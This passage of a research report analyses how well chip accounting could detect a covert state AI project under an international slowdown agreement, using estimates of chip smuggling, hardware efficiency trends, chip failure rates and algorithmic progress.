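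The second method started from the black market inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total because some buyers probably arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from their distributions, which narrowed the interval. The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on guesses about activity that nobody observed.

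An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, was 452,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their estimates are not independent.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Records can expose even very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and other data to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought as part of larger contracts.

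Of these cases, Megaspeed's is the closest to a real exercise in chip accounting. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of them reached China. The case suggests that counting chips on site can reveal a large shortfall even when the owner is known.

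Inspectors under an agreement might lose track of fewer than 3% of the world's chips, since they could follow each chip from the factory. But reporters found many smugglers through the advertisements they used to find customers, and a government that kept the chips for its own project would not need to advertise.

### A state that begins before the agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, describes a deal under which the United States and China slow down AI development. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's policies competently.

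Those percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000. The scenario assumes a much larger stock by the time of the deal. Its median estimate for the covert project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects it. If that is at most 1.4% of the world's compute, the world must have more than 100 million H100-equivalents.

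The top of the range, 1.4%, is less than half of the 3% that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already taken to China. The figures are not directly comparable, because the smuggling happened over a longer period and under weaker controls than the scenario assumes, but the comparison still makes 1.4% look attainable for a government. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

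American officials might notice that 1% of the world's chips were missing but be unable to tell whether China had taken them or the records were wrong. China could easily deny an accusation based on a discrepancy of that size.

### The gap grows with the stock

Even a small percentage error leaves many chips unaccounted for when the stock is large. A 1% error in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000 H100-equivalents, and in a stock of 200 million it is 2 million.

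The world's stock of AI chips could reach 200 million H100-equivalents within a few years. Epoch AI finds that the amount of compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also grew at that rate from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would reach 50 million at the end of 2026 and 200 million in mid-2028. Growth may be slowing, though the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

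The table applies several error rates to these stocks, with all quantities in H100-equivalents.

| Share missing | Stock of 20 million | Stock of 50 million | Stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the Plan A estimate) | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 1.4% (high end of the Plan A estimate) | 280,000 | 700,000 | 2.8 million |
| 3% (approximate share smuggled to China) | 600,000 | 1.5 million | 6 million |

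If S(t) is the world's stock of chips at date t and e is the share that can go missing unnoticed, the detection limit of chip accounting is e × S(t). This limit rises as factories make more chips, while the compute that a covert project requires falls. To keep the limit at 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could miss no more than one in 2,000 if the stock were 20 million, and no more than one in 20,000 if it were 200 million.

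However, the error could shrink as a percentage of the stock. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are the hardest to account for, and their number stops growing once tracking starts. Suppose that a million H100-equivalents are missing when the stock is 20 million, and that inspectors then lose track of only 0.1% of new production. When the stock reached 200 million, another 180,000 would be missing, for a total of about 1.2 million. If 5% of the stock were still missing, the total would be 10 million.

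The size of the gap therefore depends on when tracking starts and how accurate it is. An agreement could also stop the gap from growing by halting chip production. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead lets the stock of monitored chips grow and puts its tightest limits on algorithms. Its inspectors would have to become more accurate every year to keep the number of missing chips constant.

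## How fast does better hardware shrink the facility?

If AI chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI has measured, a fixed amount of compute will need about a fifth as much electricity in five years. But a covert project would get the full benefit only if it could keep replacing its chips with new ones, which is hard if inspectors track every chip from the factory.

### Watts and dollars

Energy efficiency is computing speed per watt. When it doubles, the same compute draws half the power and needs half the cooling, so the site is harder to detect. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. When it doubles, the same compute costs half as much. The lower cost leaves a smaller trail of payments and lets more governments and companies afford a project, but it does not by itself make the facility harder to see.

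Scher and Thiergart list price-performance among the reasons a given capability will need less hardware over time, but a lower price only means that a buyer spends less on the same hardware. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because, according to Epoch AI, Google pays little more than the cost of making the chip, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia gave up that margin, the H100's price-performance would jump, but the chip would give off as much heat as before.

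The two rates have also been similar in practice. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat. A project with a fixed budget could therefore buy more compute every year, but its site would draw about as much power as before if it spent the whole budget. The site would shrink only if the project kept its compute the same.

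### The fall in price

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI calculated this rate from 24 kinds of chip, weighting them by spending and adjusting prices for inflation. The rate includes the price of the chips but not of the servers around them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

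Most of the growth came from a single change of chip. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The confidence interval reflects the scatter over these 12 quarters, not the uncertainty about whether the next generation will bring as large a gain. The long-run rate is lower. Epoch AI reports a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, which is close to the factor of 1.3 a year that Scher and Thiergart cite.

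An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so 10,000 of them would cost $260 million. If the 49% trend continued, the same compute would cost about $35 million five years later, or between $21 million and $56 million across the interval. A major state could afford any of these sums, so the trend matters more for smaller states and companies. Buyers subject to export controls may get less for their money. The H20, which Nvidia sold to the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

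### The fall in power

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares leading graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. That analysis gives no confidence interval and was published before Blackwell chips were available.

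Some of Epoch AI's other figures imply slower progress. Its overview of AI chips gives the 40% rate, at which efficiency would double in about two years, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. It also says that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an average gain of 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 26% a year. The overview may have taken its 2.7-year figure from this study, which found that doubling time for GPUs in general.

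Scher and Thiergart's rate of 1.6 times a year is higher than any of these. They cite an undated Epoch AI page and don't explain how the number was derived. Their rate could be higher because analysts measure different things.

The most likely reason for the difference is arithmetic precision. A chip that works with shorter numbers does more operations per second for the same power, and halving the length roughly doubles the speed. One halving spread over five years adds about 15% a year, enough to raise the yearly improvement from a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. So even if 1.6 was right for the past, lower precision can't sustain that rate for much longer.

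The trend can also depend on whether it is drawn through the most efficient chips or the ones most people buy. In 2024 the most efficient chip in Epoch AI's comparison was Meta's MTIA, which reached up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, against 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. The 1.6 may instead be the growth rate for the speed of a single chip, since Epoch AI gives that same rate for single-chip speed since 2015. Speed per watt has grown more slowly because newer chips also draw more power.

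Finally, whole buildings, which are what sensors detect, may not improve as fast as their chips. GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* attributes a significant share of the rest to cooling. Suppose the chips in a 10 MW site draw 4 MW. If new chips halve that and nothing else changes, the site still draws 8 MW. In practice the cooling load would fall too, but the site would improve as fast as its chips only if the servers, networking and cooling all improved at the same rate.

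Colossus 2, a large modern data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, offers a rough check. Epoch AI lists it at 1,246 MW of computing equipment and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that it uses B200s and the newer B300s. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts. That is 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or 1.45 with Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 1.7 times as much compute per watt as the H100 server. The B200 and B300 came out two to three years after the H100, so the gain works out at 20% to 31% a year.

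This is only one step between generations, and Epoch AI's figures for the site are estimates. But together with the slower rates above, it suggests that 1.4 times a year is a little high for a whole facility and 1.6 is too high.

### What happens to a 10 MW site

Including cooling and electrical losses, Colossus 2 would use between 1.0 and 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. About 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a fair starting point for a site with the newest chips. The table projects this figure forward, assuming the owner can replace all the chips whenever better ones come out. The lowest rate comes from Epoch AI's older study.

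| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site after five years | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents after five years | Years until 10,000 H100-equivalents need only 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 32,000 | 3.1 MW | 10.0 |
| 1.4 times | 54,000 | 1.9 MW | 6.8 |
| 1.6 times | 105,000 | 1.0 MW | 4.9 |

If hardware improves 1.4 times a year, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would drop below 5 MW in just over two years, making it too small for large cooling towers to make economic sense. After about seven years, it would need no more cooling than a large hotel. At the slowest rate in the table, reaching that point would take about three years longer.

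The gain could be larger for a project that relied on AI systems to do its research. H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, and newer chips may have other advantages when they run AI agents (systems that do long tasks on their own). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

### A project with no new chips

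All these projections assume a supply of new chips. If chip tracking worked perfectly, a covert project would get none, and its energy efficiency would stop improving. A site that drew 10 MW at the start would still draw 10 MW five years later if all its chips still worked. Better hardware could not then bring the required compute below the detection limit, though better algorithms still could.

The project's power draw would depend on which chips it started with. According to Epoch AI's comparison, A100s would need about three times as much power as B200s to provide the same compute. A halt to chip production would also remove the reason for a gap to open between the covert project and everyone else, since no one would be getting better hardware.

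### How long the hidden chips would last

The project's chips would also start to fail. One argument in the debate over *AI 2040: Plan A* is that most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. For most to break in that time, about 13% of the chips still working would have to fail each year.

The strongest evidence for a rate that high comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a 2020 study of Titan by Ostrouchov and colleagues. Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted around 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* converts this to a failure rate of 0.3 a year, which would leave about 22% of the chips working after five years.

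But Titan may be a poor guide to modern chips. Some of its GPUs failed much earlier than expected, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, which suggests the average reflects problems with the earlier units as well as ordinary wear. *GATE* also applies one constant rate to all chips, although a faulty batch would fail early and a sound one might last for years before starting to wear out.

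Some evidence from newer hardware is available, but it covers errors, not lifetimes. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a research system that includes A100s and H100s. It projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the work itself requires, to cover for GPUs that are out of action. For a site of 10,000 chips, that means another 500 to 2,000. But a chip can produce an error without being permanently broken, and some of the errors on Delta did not stop the running job.

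Other figures describe how long chips stay competitive. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Companies switch because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, and the old ones remain in wide use. Berg and Ho assume, for accounting purposes, that chips lose their value over four years. A covert project that couldn't get anything better would have no reason to retire a working chip.

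The five-year claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Nvidia released the H100 only in 2022, so nobody has yet observed a large group of them over five years of use. The failure rate greatly affects how many chips a project would need at the start. To have 10,000 working after five years, it would need about 13,000 if 5% failed each year, 20,000 if 13% did, and 45,000 at *GATE*'s rate. A larger reserve would leave more chips unaccounted for. But a government that managed to hide 100,000 chips would have about 22,000 working after five years even at *GATE*'s rate, so failures alone would not end a large project.

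Chip failures would not make the project more efficient either. Broken chips draw no power, so the site would become harder to detect as chips failed, but its compute would fall as fast as its power use.

### A project with some new chips

If factories keep making chips for monitored data centres, as they would under *AI 2040: Plan A*, a covert project might obtain a few of them and get part of the benefit of better hardware. Suppose a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents replaces half its compute with chips five years newer, and energy efficiency has improved by 1.4 times a year. The old half still draws 5 MW and the new half draws 0.9 MW, so the site's total falls from 10 MW to 5.9 MW. Replacing all the chips would cut it to 1.9 MW, so replacing half the compute brings half the possible saving.

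Replacing half the compute in this example would take only 5,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The number of chips needed would also fall over time. If the speed of a single chip keeps increasing 1.6-fold each year, a chip made five years from now will do the work of about ten made today, so inspectors would have to notice the loss of a tenth as many chips.

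## How fast does algorithmic progress cut the compute needed?

Better algorithms could reduce the compute a covert project needs, even if it never got another chip. Researchers estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 1.6 to 60 each year. Most central estimates are between 3 and 20, well above the factor of 1.4 by which chips' energy efficiency improves each year. But the margins of error are very wide, and the highest rates come from matching models that somebody had already built.

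### What the rate measures

Let C(t) be the compute needed at date t, in years, to train a model that reaches a fixed level of performance. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is

g = C(t) / C(t + 1).

If matching a certain model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago and takes 3 × 10²⁴ today, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of g = 3 in a year. Some researchers instead report the halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. This is 7.6 months when g is 3 and 3 months when g is 16.

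The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the measured gain includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra inputs don't explain.

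Researchers commonly estimate how fast algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed in two ways. They fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date across many models, or they choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The second method requires fewer assumptions, but it leaves only a handful of models for each score.

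### Fitting performance against compute and date

The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text. In simplified form, they fitted

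L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is the date. The terms e^(at) and e^(bt) make a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, perform better each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) a year.

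One estimate is that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a similar range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

The interval probably understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Compute grew and algorithms improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any one time. Ho later acknowledged an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

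The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem before answering.

To measure progress on a wider range of skills, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

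capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

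This figure is very sensitive to k. If b rises at the same rate, Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 4.4 times a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12 times. When Ho and colleagues (2025) also estimated the rise in b separately for each generation, Llama 2 gave 4 times and Llama 3.1 gave 20 times. Across all three generations, which contain only 12 models, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1's k is so low and are more suspicious of its results.

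Other reasonable choices also change the answer, even with largely the same data. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7 times a year, although the team expected this method to come out too low. A single regression on compute and date gave 20 times a year, with an interval from 7 to 40.

### Comparing the cheapest models

Ho and colleagues (2025) also compared the models that needed the least compute within narrow bands of capability. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10. They considered this method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

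Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, uses the same kind of comparison as its main evidence. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each multiple of five points on the index, Scher took the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them.

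The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. The weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. Scher chose the weights by judgement, partly to favour scores with more record-setting models. The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Without the steepest one, the weighted average would be about 25-fold, while the median would barely change.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months after that model came out, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly one-eleventh as much.

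Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

### The objections to MIRI's estimate

One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic reasoned that later models would match these two with less compute even without any great advance. Scher removed both models and recalculated. The median stayed at 16 times, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but thought the fall in the average was still large for removing two models.

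The critic also thought the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. One version of the analysis, which included models with poorly known compute, gave a rate above 10¹⁶ times a year for one score. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above 3 times a year. The critic agreed that 3 was too low an estimate for catching up with existing models.

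Another objection was that benchmarks may make newer models look better than they are, because developers may tune the models to do well on them and test questions can leak into training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Scher and the critic disagreed more about reasoning models, which do extra computation each time they answer a question. Scher compared reasoning to earlier inventions and counted it as algorithmic progress. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good guide to the total compute needed for a result, but that reasoning models shift some of that compute from training to use.

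Some of the data are also missing or doubtful. OpenAI's o1 may have matched Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, but it can't be included because nobody outside the company has a good enough estimate of its training compute. Some older models' scores on the index were only estimates, but Scher found similar rates when starting from July 2024, after which most models had been properly tested.

Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, but expected this measure to overstate real progress.

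### Estimates from 2026

Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter and gave a best guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most of the estimates, this guess is meant to include progress in the later stages of training. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it was unlikely to be a coincidence that several different approaches all pointed to a severalfold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

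The NanoGPT speedrun, a more controlled source of evidence, gives a lower rate. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The organisers document the methods behind every record, so researchers know exactly what changed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) calculates that compute efficiency at this scale improved by about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 times with a rough allowance for better data. The contest has its own biases, because competitors may find tricks that work only for this task and the rules fix the size of the model.

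*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what score models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the best scores of earlier models at each level of compute predicted those of later models well. In mathematics, later models kept doing better with the same compute. If the best score at a given level of compute hardly changes, the compute needed for that score can't be falling 16-fold a year, so the result is hard to reconcile with the highest estimates, except in mathematics.

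The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times (median) or 57 times (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
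| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun contest with small models | 1.6 times, or 2.2 with better data | None given |

The newest work has not settled the disagreement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that estimates differ by a factor of ten. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3x to 60x per year.

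### Catching up and moving the frontier

Much of the disagreement arises because matching an existing model is easier than surpassing it. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leading developers do something new with the compute they have. Catch-up progress is simpler to measure, since researchers need only release dates, scores and training compute. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

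Catching up may be faster because later developers know the capability is possible and may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency even though somebody had to train the larger model first.

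Ho and colleagues (2025) left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason. Scher kept them in, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Each choice suits a different question, but the choice may have only a small effect on the estimate. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, their estimate fell from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5.

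The rate an agreement should assume depends on what a covert project is trying to do. A project trying to reproduce a model from before a halt could learn from that model's outputs, so the catch-up rate is a reasonable guide. A project trying to surpass existing models has no stronger model to learn from. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the same compute. Applying a rate of 16 or 60 to such a project would probably overstate how fast its compute requirement falls.

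### Better data, different tests and longer answers

Better data may explain a large part of the measured gains. Ho thinks it accounts for most of them, partly because the basic design of language models has changed too little to explain such fast progress. Developers now filter training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach is less convinced. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with less than a third of the original training text. But GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, so some of the saving came from using data more sensibly.

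The rate also depends on the test used to measure it. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5 a year for text prediction and two general-knowledge and science tests, but by a factor of more than 10 for mathematics and coding. Developers have worked especially hard on mathematics and coding, and Gundlach finds it more plausible that data drives progress on specialised tests like these. An average that gives more weight to mathematics and coding will therefore show faster progress.

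Reasoning models raise the measured rate of algorithmic progress because the measure counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. In Scher's example, the newer Qwen model needed less compute to train but produced about 60 million tokens (short pieces of text) to complete the benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the benchmarks cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. The difference would matter little to a project that needed a few answers, but a project running thousands of AI researchers all day would continuously need more chips and money.

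### Five years of progress

Over five years, small differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compound into large differences in the compute needed. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, roughly the scale of the largest known training runs. The last column shows how long eight H100-equivalents would take to train it at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed.

| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | Time on eight H100-equivalents |
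|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 670 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 31 days |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 2.4 days |
| 16 times | 10²⁰ | 6 hours |

The result of a 16-fold yearly fall in compute is hard to believe. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took between 1 and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, according to figures Gundlach quotes. If the compute needed kept falling 16-fold a year, in five years anyone could match one of today's largest models with at most a tenth of GPT-2's compute. If it fell 60-fold a year, they would need about 700 times less than that.

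If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year for five years, the total reduction would be about a million-fold, far larger than any in the historical record. Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated that their much lower rate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they found no two models in their data that differed by even 10,000-fold. They warned against extending the trend over many years, and said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models as good as much larger ones.

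The data behind the 16-fold rate also cover too short a period to support a five-year projection. Five of the nine lines that counted towards Scher's weighted average covered less than a year. Over short periods, a difference between two developers can look like rapid progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold drop repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

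Some gains also happen only once. According to Ho's review, early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some benchmarks. Suppose the compute needed fell 16-fold a year for two years, or 256-fold in total, and the switch to reasoning accounted for 10-fold of that. The remaining progress would be about 5-fold a year. If only that continued, the model in the table would take 3 × 10²² FLOP after five years, about 300 times as much as in the simple projection.

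Progress has been uneven over longer periods too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. They attribute 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one change, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today. Progress could therefore be much slower than average over a five-year period with no invention of that importance, or faster if there is one.

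Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, this caused AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. The speed of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. These results are a reason not to treat even a tenfold improvement per year as a firm upper limit, although the simulations do not model a research ban.

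Small projects may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important advances have needed a lot of compute to show their benefits.

### What the training figures leave out

Most of the estimates cover only the final training run, and mainly its pre-training stage. Scher assumed that later training added less than 10% to the compute for the vast majority of models in the data, but noted exceptions such as Grok 4. Developers publish so little about later training that Ho could not find a reliable trend for it. These estimates also leave out experiments before the final run and the compute that other models used to generate training data.

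Tadepalli separates the compute used for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers, but models only the last. This leaves open whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold back progress.

Running a model of fixed ability has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for leading models. It attributes a factor of about 3 per year to algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. None of these studies gives a comparable estimate for experiments.

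The part of a project whose compute needs fall slowest can therefore determine how much compute the whole project needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project spends 20% of its compute on the final training run, 40% on running AI researchers and 40% on experiments. If the compute needed for training and AI researchers falls 3-fold a year but the compute for experiments stays the same, the project will still need about 40% of its original compute after five years, even though the compute for the training run will have fallen 243-fold. In practice, experiments would probably shrink too, since a smaller final run needs smaller tests, but nobody has measured by how much.

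## Would a covert project share in those algorithmic gains?

A covert project would start with every algorithm published before the agreement began. After that, its compute needs would probably fall more slowly than the published rates suggest. Those rates come from an open field in which researchers share many of their ideas and developers train on more compute every year. A covert project would work alone on a limited stock of chips, although it could copy whatever others published or failed to protect.

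### Improvements that save more in large runs

An algorithmic improvement is scale-dependent if it saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as f(C), where C is the compute a developer needs to reach some level of performance with the old method and C / f(C) is the compute needed with the new one. This gain is constant for a scale-independent improvement but rises with C for a scale-dependent one, which might halve the compute for a small run and cut it a hundredfold for a large one.

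To see which kind had mattered more, the team took a tiny modern transformer and swapped its newer components for older ones, one at a time. None of the newer components made training even twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes predicted a 3.4-fold improvement, but reversing all four at once showed only a 1.3-fold gain.

The team then trained LSTMs (the older design) and transformers at a range of sizes, and fitted a curve to each:

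L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the model's prediction error, 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer's error therefore falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage keeps widening. On these curves, every 100-fold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about six. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the smaller inventions hardly changed the slope.

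Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, a better way of dividing compute between model size and amount of training text. They calculated its effect from published formulas instead of testing it.

For runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. A rough allowance for better data and other changes that the team did not test raises this to about 76-fold, or 1.5 times a year, which is about as fast as the energy efficiency of chips has improved.

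The estimate extrapolates very far from experiments on transformers with fewer than 30 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold total could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The gap between the exponents might also be smaller if large LSTMs were better tuned, since developers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs.

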